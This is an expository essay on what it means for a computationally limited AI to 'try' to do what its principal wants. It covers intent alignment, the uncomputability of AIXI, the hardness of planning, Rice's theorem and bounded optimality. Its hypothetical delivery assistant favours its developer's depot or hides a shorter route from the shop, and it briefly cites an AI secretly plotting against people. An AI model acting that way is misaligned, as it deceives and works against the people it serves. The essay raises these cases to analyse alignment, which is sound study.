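# Bounded optimality and what it means for a computationally limited AI agent to try

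## What it means for an AI system to try to do what someone wants

In research on AI safety, *alignment* is the relation people hope will hold between an AI system and its principal, the person or body on whose behalf the system acts. On one influential account, an aligned system is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. The word "trying" is harder to apply to machines than to people. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, suggests an obvious definition, which is that an agent tries by picking the action it believes will have the best results on average. No real machine can do this in general, because finding the best action takes time and memory, and every machine has limited amounts of both.

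A program is *boundedly optimal* if it does at least as well, on average over some set of environments, as any other program that could run on the same machine. Whether doing well within the machine's limits can stand in for trying depends on what "trying" means.

### Christiano's definition

The account of alignment as trying comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano used a more specific name, *intent alignment*, which helps distinguish this property from wider uses of "alignment".

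Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing her best for H. She can misunderstand an instruction. She can miss a bad side effect because she knows too little about the world, or foresee it without realizing that H would mind. She might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these mistakes makes her less aligned, because the definition concerns her motives, not her knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make her a better assistant, but it wouldn't change the fact that she was already trying. However, if an assistant cannot recognize H or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether it is aligned.

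The definition depends on which of two readings of "what H wants" is meant. Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading (about the thing), "what H wants" refers to oranges, so A is not trying to get what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading (about the description), A is trying to get whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading and counts A as aligned.

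An agent with a de dicto aim has a reason to find out what H wants before it leaves for the shop. Christiano writes that the agent should decide whether to ask based on its best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can still be aligned if it misjudges this and stays silent when it should have asked. The definition therefore allows for mistakes about fruit, about H, and about when to look into H's preferences.

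This definition is very lenient, and Christiano, its author, calls it "extremely imprecise". He says it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system at all. He rejects inferring a system's motives from the objective its developers optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that maximizing fitness is what motivates them. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying".

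### Motivation and competence

In a comment under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a reason for using such a loose definition, and several other readers praised his explanation. Everybody in the field wants AI systems that do what people want. The usual approach is to define the desired behavior and then build something that produces it. Shah calls these two parts definition and optimization, and they come naturally to anyone who models an AI system as maximizing a given function. He read Christiano as dividing the problem differently, into building a system that is trying to do what people want (motivation) and making it good enough to succeed (competence).

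Shah thought that the urgent danger falls almost entirely under motivation. A well-motivated system will make mistakes, but he considered it much less likely to cause human extinction. He could easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not a person who knows how to derive the optimal behavior for his goals, so helpful people show that the motivation problem has at least one kind of solution. He also hoped that a small error in motivation would do less harm than a small error in a definition of what people want. A powerful optimizer given a slightly wrong definition may push hard toward exactly the cases that the definition gets wrong, while a slightly worse motive might make little difference, depending on what "slightly worse" means for a motive. He considered the proposal's informality a drawback, because the expected-utility approach comes with mathematics and motivation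 and competence did not.

Wei Dai, who had pressed Christiano on the definition before the post appeared, doubted that motivation and competence separate cleanly. The example they discussed was a perfect imitation of a human who wants to help H, connected to a superintelligent question-answering machine to make it more competent. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, the machine starts optimizing for something harmful, and the world is destroyed. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted the result nor foresaw it. Dai replied that once the harmful optimization begins, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. Shah then conceded that the combined system fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motivation. Christiano judged that the combination is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such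 questions.

In Dai's science-fiction case, the same failure was one of competence when the three men looked at the imitation and one of motivation when they looked at the whole system. This problem also applies to more realistic agents, because any agent that has to limit how much it thinks is likely to have parts, such as one that proposes options, one that estimates, and one that decides when to stop. Asking whether the agent was trying therefore requires specifying which part or combination of parts is meant.

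### The expected-utility formula

The formal stand-in from decision theory looks like a way to remove the vagueness. Let the agent choose the action $a$ for which the following sum is largest:

$$\sum_{o} P_A(o \mid a)\, U_H(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action open to the agent A, such as sending a van along a certain route, and $o$ is a possible outcome. $P_A(o \mid a)$ is how likely A thinks outcome $o$ is, from 0 to 1, given that A takes action $a$ (the vertical bar means "given"). The subscript A shows that these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. $U_H(o)$ is the utility of the outcome to the principal H, a number that is higher the more H values that outcome. The sign $\sum_o$ means that we multiply probability by utility for every possible outcome and add up the results. The total is the action's *expected utility*, an average of the outcomes' utilities in which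 likelier outcomes count more.

Suppose finishing a delivery round on time is worth 100 to H, and finishing late is worth 40. A thinks the first route gives it a 90% chance of finishing on time, so that route's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. If the second route gives it a 70% chance, that route's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, so A should choose the first.

This formulation is attractive because it separates motive from knowledge. $P_A$ represents what the agent knows, and $U_H$ represents the interests it serves. Christiano's well-meaning assistant who lacks information is an agent with the right utility but poor probabilities.

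There is a wrinkle, though. $U_H$ stands for what H in fact values, so the formula as written expresses the de re reading, and the apple-buyer fails it. To get the de dicto reading, A needs beliefs about H's utility as well, and has to average over the possibilities:

$$\sum_{u} P_A(u) \sum_{o} P_A(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Each $u$ is one utility function that H might have, and $P_A(u)$ is how likely A thinks it is. (This version assumes that A's action does not change what H wants.) Suppose A is 80% sure that H wants apples rather than oranges, and the right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong fruit 0. Buying apples then has an expected utility of 0.8, and buying oranges 0.2. Asking first secures the right fruit but causes some annoyance $c$, so it is worth $1 - c$. A should ask whenever $c$ is below 0.2. This calculation includes all the considerations Christiano listed: how much the choice matters,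 how sure A is, and how annoying it would be to ask. Shah later drew a similar connection to *assistance games*, a formal model in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions a human might have and learns about them by interacting with the human. He said these games seem to formalize an aligned agent in a toy setting.

For a principal whose wishes are fairly plain, the shorter formula will do. The trouble with both versions lies elsewhere.

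### A van, twelve deliveries and ten seconds

Suppose a shop gives an AI assistant ten seconds to plan tomorrow's delivery route. The van must make 12 deliveries and return to the shop. It can carry only half of the day's goods at a time, so after the sixth delivery it must reload at one of four depots. Three have no connection to the assistant, but the fourth belongs to the company that developed it, which earns a fee whenever a van reloads there. The shop wants every delivery made on time with as little driving as possible, and does not care about the fee.

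The formula requires the best of all possible tours. Twelve locations can follow one another in 479,001,600 different orders, and with a choice of four depots this makes 1,916,006,400 tours. Suppose that the assistant simulates a thousand complete tours per second. In ten seconds it gets through 10,000 of them, about one in 190,000. To examine them all it would need some 22 days, by which time the shop has presumably found another way to deliver its goods. (Cleverer methods exist for a problem of this size, and the example denies them to the assistant so that the arithmetic stays simple.)

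The assistant's beliefs fall short of the formula too. Its records show that a certain bridge is closed until ten in the morning to vans over 3.5 tonnes, that the shop's van weighs 3.8 tonnes, and that one promising tour would put the van on the bridge at 9:40. These facts are enough to show that the van cannot complete the tour as planned, but four seconds in, the assistant has not yet put them together and still rates the tour as very likely to finish on time. $P_A$ could be either this high probability or the probability of zero that the assistant's own information supports. The formula can use only one of them, and it gives sensible advice only with the second, which the assistant does not have.

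The system also has limited time, so any second it spends reordering deliveries is unavailable for trying another depot or checking the bridge. The formula ranks tours as though ranking them took no time. One could treat each calculation as an action and choose among calculations by expected utility, but making that choice also takes calculation, which uses up part of the same ten seconds.

An obvious fix is to judge an agent by what it would do without these limits. In the exchange that led to the post, Dai suggested something like this to Christiano, proposing to call an AI X% aligned if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically feasible. Christiano objected that this measure covers only how the agent behaves with infinite computation, not what happens when people run it in the real world. He was willing to call the idealized property "asymptotically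 aligned", but wanted to keep "aligned" for systems as their builders implement them. His objection also applies to the van, because the shop's assistant has ten seconds to plan, and its ability to plan a flawless tour in 22 days is of little use to the shop.

### Being wrong about what someone wants

After ten seconds the assistant proposes a tour that reloads at its developer's depot. A tour through one of the other depots would have been 14 minutes shorter. The assistant may have taken the depots in alphabetical order and run out of time before it got far with the rest, or it may have been sending business to its developer. Either way, the shop sees the same tour, and the assistant has failed to maximize the shop's expected utility. The two cases are quite different under Christiano's definition, since an assistant that ran out of time may well have been trying to do what the shop wanted.

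In his exchange with Dai, Christiano said that an AI which fails to notice a moral problem has made an error but can still be aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned because it knows that its principal does not want this and hides the plot for that reason. By the same reasoning, an assistant that found the shorter tour and hid it from the shop would be misaligned. Dai worried about the less clear cases in between. He argued that some errors about a person's values must be so severe that one would stop describing the AI as trying to do what that person wants, but he did not know which ones.

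Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment, stated the difficulty most clearly in the comments on Christiano's post, where she also argued that flawed reasoning could lead a well-meaning agent to catastrophe. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's goals from their behavior using assumptions about how people act. If those assumptions are bad, the method could infer an entirely wrong goal. In the van example, the assistant might study the shop's old bookings and conclude that the shop likes the developer's depot for its own sake, when the shop's previous software had selected that depot by default. The assistant would then diligently pursue this imaginary preference. Shah replied that such a system is not intent aligned, though he granted that the case is fuzzy and expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone with all the facts.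 Kosoy suspected that the verdict depends partly on how an observer interprets the algorithm.

She asked where the line is between being wrong about what the user wants and optimizing something unrelated to it. Christiano's definition alone does not answer her, because to apply it, someone must already have decided what the system is trying to do, which is the point in dispute. Drawing the line would take some further test.

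## Why no agent can maximize expected utility exactly

The van's assistant ran out of time, but an agent may also fall short of the expected-utility formula for other reasons. Some quantities cannot be computed by any program, however long it runs. Others are computable in principle, but the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no foreseeable machine could finish it. Even a modest calculation can finish too late to act on. These obstacles have different causes, and a faster computer helps much more with some than with others.

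### Quantities that no program can compute

The best-known uncomputable agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised to describe ideal behavior in an unknown environment. As Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI acts in steps, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. It starts by considering, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each gets a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program's length, so simple environments count as more probable. Environments that predict the observations badly then lose weight. At every step AIXI follows the policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that makes this sum largest:

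$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here $\nu$ is a possible environment, $w_\nu$ is its current weight, and $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the policy $\pi$ would collect there on average. This is the expected-utility formula again, with reward in place of the principal's utility and a fixed rule for setting the agent's beliefs.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If one could, an environment could run that program to predict AIXI's next action. Suppose this environment gives no reward while AIXI acts as predicted, and the full reward of 1 at every step once AIXI does anything else. Since the environment is a program, AIXI gives it some positive starting weight $w$. AIXI learns to predict the rewards its own behavior brings, so the value it expects from acting as predicted eventually falls below $w$. Deviating has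 an expected value of at least $w$, because it would bring the full reward if this environment is the real one. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts its actions correctly.

An agent that settles for actions within a small margin of the best is easier to compute. Leike and Hutter showed that a nearly optimal AIXI is *limit-computable*, meaning that some program produces a series of answers that eventually settle on the right one, though the user never learns when this has happened. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision", rather than to a precision the user picks in advance. The margin matters because a program that compares two ever-improving estimates may never determine whether two actions are equal in value or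 differ by a tiny amount.

Leike and Hutter are more pessimistic in their abstract, where they state that AIXI is not limit-computable and that finite computation therefore cannot approximate it. This applies to Hutter's older way of adding up rewards over an endless future, which counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. An agent using it would turn down a reward of 1 if the environment ended right afterwards, and would instead take a tiny reward followed by no further reward, forever. For some choices of the programming language that fixes the weights, even a nearly optimal version of this agent is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter obtained the more favorable result by counting every reward the agent collects, and that result holds for any such language.

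Much of the difficulty arises because AIXI doesn't know its environment's probabilities. If an agent knows these probabilities and a program can compute them, Leike and Hutter's results imply that a nearly optimal policy is computable in the ordinary sense.

Maximizing expected utility can be difficult even for an agent that knows how its environment works. Planning researchers often use a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. In a *partially observable* version, the agent cannot see the state directly and receives only signals about it. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every partially observable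 problem whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given threshold.

Their theorem holds even with *discounting*, under which later rewards count for less and less. No algorithm can always determine whether a discounting agent's best policy clears the threshold. However, the agent can still compute a nearly optimal policy, because it can ignore everything after some distant date and lose only a small, predictable amount of reward. Without discounting, approximation is undecidable too.

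### Problems that are computable but too large

Hutter's own remedy for uncomputability was AIXItl, a restricted agent in which $t$ limits computing time per step and $l$ limits program length in bits. Every program within these limits must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to length $l_P$ and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their reward. At each step it runs the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

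Each step takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, and the initial search takes time of the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. If $l$ is 100, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs to consider, though 100 bits can store only about a dozen letters of ordinary text. The initial search usually takes even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible, at best, for toy environments.

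The guarantee also covers only programs within AIXItl's limits with a short enough proof that they never overstate their expected reward. AIXItl does at least as well as any of these, measured by the rewards they can provably claim. Hutter acknowledged that an excellent program might be unable to justify its choices in a reasonable time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that whether AIXItl converges on AIXI as its limits grow also depends on the strength of the proof system.

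The van's problem is smaller. If we ignore the depots and delivery times for now and count the shop as one of 12 locations on a round trip, there are 11!/2 = 19,958,400 different tours, since a tour has the same length in both directions. With 30 locations there are 29!/2, or about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$. At a thousand tours per second, the assistant would need about five and a half hours to check every tour of 12 locations and 140 billion billion years to check every tour of 30.

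A problem with this many possible answers can still be easy. Thirty parcels can be ordered in about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways, some sixty times the number of tours, yet any computer can sort them by weight immediately, because it only needs to compare them in pairs. A planner can also avoid checking most of the tours by recording only which locations the van has visited and where it is now. For 30 locations this leaves about 7.8 billion situations, which a powerful computer can handle. But each extra location still slightly more than doubles the number, and nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth on every possible map.

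Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast program can check the evidence for a "yes". One such question is whether the van has a tour shorter than 200 kilometers, because a program can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances. Finding the shortest tour is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that problems like this one have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

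Planning under uncertainty can be harder still. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares planning problems by how much of the state the agent can see. If the agent sees the full state, polynomial-time methods exist. If it sees nothing, the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is NP-hard and also in NP. If it sees only part of the state and has a limited number of steps, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*. A program can solve such a problem with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, though perhaps only over a very long time. A fast method for it would also yield a fast method for every other problem solvable in that much memory. Those problems include everything in NP, so a fast method is even less likely to exist than for an NP-complete problem.

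Planning is harder for an agent that receives signals than for one that sees nothing, because it needs instructions for every sequence of signals it might get instead of a single list of actions. With two possible signals per step, thirty steps give more than a billion sequences. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited preparation, there is most likely no general way to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while acting.

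The agent's probabilities can also be hard to calculate. A *Bayesian belief network* is a diagram showing how uncertain facts, such as the van's weight, the bridge's opening hours and whether a delivery will be late, directly influence one another. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, extended the result to estimates. Always answering "one half" keeps the error to at most one half without any computation, but guaranteeing any smaller fixed error for every network and every set of observations is NP-hard. An agent may therefore have all the information it needs but no fast way to work out what that information implies, a limitation that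 ordinary probability theory does not account for.

### Answers that come too late

The 12-location problem is computable and small by modern standards, but the assistant cannot solve it by listing tours, because that would take five and a half hours and it has ten seconds. A computer that could check two million tours per second would finish on time. Whether a computation finishes on time depends on the method, the machine and the deadline, so better equipment can fix this kind of failure, but it cannot make an uncomputable problem computable.

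An agent may miss a deadline even when its planning problem can be solved in polynomial time. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling pointed out in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that fully observed planning problems can be solved efficiently in theory, but that solving large ones quickly would need better practical algorithms. The theoretical efficiency is relative to the number of states, which can itself be enormous. If thirty roads may each be open or blocked, their conditions alone make more than a billion states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that these problems are among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so running many processors in parallel is unlikely to solve them dramatically faster.

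The world changes while the assistant computes. If it spends twenty minutes finding the best route for nine o'clock traffic, the answer is out of date by the time it finishes.

### Checking a program for alignment

A different impossibility claim is about the people who check an AI system. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program has it.

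The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. Imagine a perfect alignment checker that looks only at behavior, and suppose that it counts a program that never outputs anything as aligned. Take any computation, and write a program that first runs this computation and then, if it finishes, sends every van to the developer's depot. The program is misaligned if the computation stops and aligned if it doesn't. The checker would thus reveal whether any computation stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. (If the checker counts the silent program as misaligned, the same argument works with good routes in place of bad ones.)

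Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and conclude that nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary model meets a given standard for its outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify safe behavior over all inputs. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system could be safe even if its safety can't be proved in a given formal framework.

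These arguments are correct about arbitrary programs, but developers can choose which programs they build. Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that handles every program correctly. Engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves well, as they have done for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. A cautious developer could accept only programs that come with such a proof, though this would mean rejecting some good ones. Gödel's theorem does not show that the program the developer wants lacks such a proof.

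Melo and colleagues themselves favor this kind of response. They want a system's architecture to guarantee alignment, and they would also require every model to halt after finitely many steps. Halting alone isn't enough, because even among programs that always stop, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program gives a certain answer to at least one of infinitely many inputs. A fixed deadline makes the problem computable, because a planner can read only a limited amount of data in ten seconds, so a checker could in principle try every possible input. But a single kilobyte of bookings can take more than $10^{2400}$ different forms, which is far too many to try. A practical proof would have to exploit the program's structure, and the serious disagreement is over whether programs structured to allow such a proof can also be capable enough to be worth building.

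These results also do not directly address intent alignment. *The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* treats safety as a matter of what a system does, while Christiano's definition concerns what the system is trying to do. Two planners might propose identical tours in every situation, one because its search is poor and the other because it favors its developer. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a property that separates them, just as it does not cover properties of a program's description, which the paper notes, such as having at most 100 states. Intent may still be no easier to verify, since many questions about a program's inner workings are undecidable too.

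Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, analyzes alignment through the complexity of agreement between humans and AI systems, a question closer to the planning results. This complexity comes in degrees, so it can distinguish alignment procedures that need many resources from those that need few, which undecidability cannot do.

### Worst cases and useful ideals

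The hardness theorems are about worst cases. Unless every problem in NP has a fast method, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a particular delivery round may still be easy. Good approximate solutions are also easier to find on ordinary maps than on the ones in the proofs. If distances are the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a fast method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest.

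Partially observed planning has weaker guarantees. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no fast method for several versions of the problem can guarantee a policy within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best, unless widely held beliefs about complexity are false. A fast method without such a guarantee may still do very well on the problems an agent usually meets, but only experience or a more specific theorem can establish whether it does.

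An agent may also be able to avoid the hard calculation by sampling. The Princeton LIPS research group's post *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, on standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate. An assistant that can simulate a few hundred realistic mornings may choose a sensible route without calculating the exact chance of a delay.

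AIXI remains useful in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence. The score averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, but a theorist can still ask whether a change to an agent would bring it closer to the bound. In the van example, someone with a free evening can measure the gap by finding the shortest 12-location tour and comparing it with the assistant's ten-second answer.

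That measurement would be an unfair test of whether the assistant was trying. If trying required exact maximization, no assistant, human or AI, would count as trying on any sizable problem. A requirement that the van's assistant could meet has to account for its machine and its ten seconds. Bounded optimality does this by comparing the assistant only with other programs that could run on the same machine within the same time limit.

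## Bounded optimality, or choosing the best program a machine can run

The idea of judging a decision-maker against its own limits comes from economics. In the 1950s Herbert Simon asked economists to stop modeling people as perfect maximizers and to study behavior suited to the information and computing power people actually have. He called the subject *bounded rationality*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. Much of his work was on *satisficing*, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard and then stopping. A satisficing van planner might accept the first tour shorter than 200 kilometers.

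In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described "type II rationality," which means maximizing expected utility while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* used the term *bounded optimality* for a system that selects whichever of its available reasoning strategies is most valuable after accounting for the computation it requires. Horvitz's example was an automated system treating a patient with breathing trouble. A method that slowly refines its estimate of the patient's condition works best at first. If the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen, a cruder method that gives a usable estimate sooner works better.

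Horvitz's system chooses among the strategies it already has. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian widened the choice to every program that a given machine can run.

### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that AI researchers might want a system to have.

A *perfectly rational* agent follows the expected-utility formula exactly and at every instant, so the van's assistant would have to give the best tour the moment the shop asked for one.

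*Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been right when it started thinking. The assistant that lists every tour is calculatively rational, but it needs 22 days to find tomorrow's route. A calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long, by Russell and Subramanian's estimate. They thought that much of AI theory had aimed for this property, which left builders of real systems to rely on trial and error.

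A *metalevel rational* agent finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision. The assistant would spend its ten seconds on exactly the calculations that lead to the best tour it can reach in that time. However, the definition doesn't count the work of choosing these calculations, which can be harder than planning the tour.

*Bounded optimality* applies to the whole program, including any part that chooses what to compute, and all of the program's running time counts. Russell and Subramanian focus on programs because programs produce both actions and computations, and because "it is over programs that designers have control."

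### The definition

The formal version starts from the *agent function* $f$, which maps everything the agent has observed so far to what it does next. "Nothing yet" is a possible output, so an agent that is still thinking has an agent function too. The *architecture* $M$ is the machine, which runs a program $l$ one time step after another. Running $l$ on $M$ produces an agent function, written $\text{Agent}(l, M)$. The functions that some program can produce on this machine form the set

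$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some program } l \text{ that } M \text{ can run} \}$$

This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, because a program has to give the right output on $M$ at the right moment, not just eventually.

To compare programs, the designer needs a utility function $U$, which scores whole histories of the world, and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, in which each environment $E$ has a probability $p(E)$. For the van, each environment could be one possible morning of deliveries. The value of a program is its average score:

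$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(l, M), E))$$

Here $\text{effects}(f, E)$ is the history that results when an agent with function $f$ acts in $E$. A boundedly optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that $M$ can run and "argmax" means the member of that set with the highest value. Perfect rationality has nearly the same formula, except that the search ranges over all agent functions, whether or not the machine can produce them.

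Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with a personal computer playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end to find the best move would run out of time and lose. The perfect agent function wins as many points as possible under these rules. This program therefore does not produce it, and Russell and Subramanian claim that no program can.

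However, a best program for the machine does exist. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold at most $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. That number has about 20 million digits, but it is finite, so at least one of the programs must have the best average result. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one.

The best program may make moves that a perfect player would reject. If it cannot look far ahead, it may score higher by steering toward quiet positions it handles well than by playing a theoretically stronger move that leads to complications where it later blunders. Someone checking the game move by move would find errors, even though no other program on that computer would score higher. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell went further, arguing that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system and that one can ask only which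 configuration does best on average.

To prove that its assistant is badly designed by this standard, the shop would need to find another program that does better over the whole range of mornings with the same ten seconds. One tour that was 14 minutes too long is not enough proof.

### Deadlines and time costs

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simple class of agents. Each agent faces a series of separate tasks and has ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a run time $t$ and a quality $q$, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the agent takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

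Their example has three procedures, which can be called quick (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), medium (0.5, 5 seconds) and slow (0.7, 7 seconds). The table gives the value of several programs when the agent knows that it has 6 seconds, when every second costs 0.05, and when the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. (The 6 seconds and the 0.05 are illustrative additions to the example.)

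| Program | Known deadline at 6 seconds | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Medium | **0.50** | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Slow | 0 | **0.35** | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.20 | 0 | **0.25** |

Russell and Subramanian proved that when the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, because running anything else first wastes time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, this is the medium procedure, because the slow one would still be running.

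With a fixed cost $c$ per second, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q - ct$. At a cost of 0.05 per second, the slow procedure is best, with a value of 0.7 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.35. All three procedures gain 0.1 in quality per second of run time, so if a second cost more than 0.1, none would be worth running.

When the deadline is uncertain, Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent receives a signal when it arrives, so the agent can still act on the best answer it has. In the full sequence, the quick procedure finishes at 2 seconds, the medium one at 7, and the slow one at 14, which is always too late. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, in which case the best available answer has quality 0.2, and between 7 and 10 seconds with probability 0.3, in which case it has quality 0.5. The sequence is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

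The medium procedure alone is worth just as much. It finishes at 5 seconds, and the deadline comes later with probability 0.5, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow procedure alone gives the best answers but is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish in time.

The tie results from the particular numbers chosen here. If the quick procedure took 1 second instead of 2, running it before the medium one would be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than any single procedure. An early, mediocre answer provides some insurance, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much it delays the better answer.

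Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes and must send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. They gave it a choice of 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with the slower ones being more accurate. The optimal sequence of networks and the best single network both did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence outperformed the single network by about 7% on the same hardware. It also coped better when the letters arrived at more irregular intervals.

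### Optimal up to a constant factor

The exact definition of bounded optimality is very sensitive to the machine. A slightly faster processor may have a different best program, which makes general theorems hard to prove. Computer scientists have the same problem with algorithms, and they usually deal with it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did something similar. They call a program $l$ *asymptotically boundedly optimal* if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every level of complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

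$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

$V^*$ is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ running $k$ times faster. The program needs only a faster machine to match every rival on hard enough problems. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs control their own running time and real deadlines are fixed.

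Under this looser standard, one program can cope with many kinds of time pressure. The *universal* program runs the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in turn. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing, then the quick procedure, then the quick one again (since nothing better fits into 4 seconds), then the slow one.

The doubling explains how much extra speed the universal program needs. Take any rival that acts at time $t$. One of the doubling deadlines lies between $t$ and $2t$, and the program for that deadline does at least as well as the rival. All the programs up to and including this one take less than $4t$ in total, because each deadline is twice the one before. A machine four times faster therefore finishes them all by time $t$. (If the component programs are themselves optimal only up to some constant factor, the speed-up has to be four times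 the largest such factor.)

In the example, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. With the uncertain deadline, it is worth about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, since the best program on the faster machine would be worth about 0.58. On the original machine, the universal program would be worth 0.16, because the slow procedure would not finish until 11 seconds had passed.

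The universal program also needs an external stopping condition. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If the value of a result instead falls steadily with time, the designer must set a quality level at which the program stops, much like a satisficer's preset level.

The asymptotic standard is too lenient for judging a particular assistant. The factor $k$ can be any constant, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster still qualifies. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with a program that meets the standard "unless $k$ were enormous", but they do not say how large is too large. A guarantee about a faster computer is little use to a shop whose assistant has ten seconds on one particular computer.

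### Which environments count

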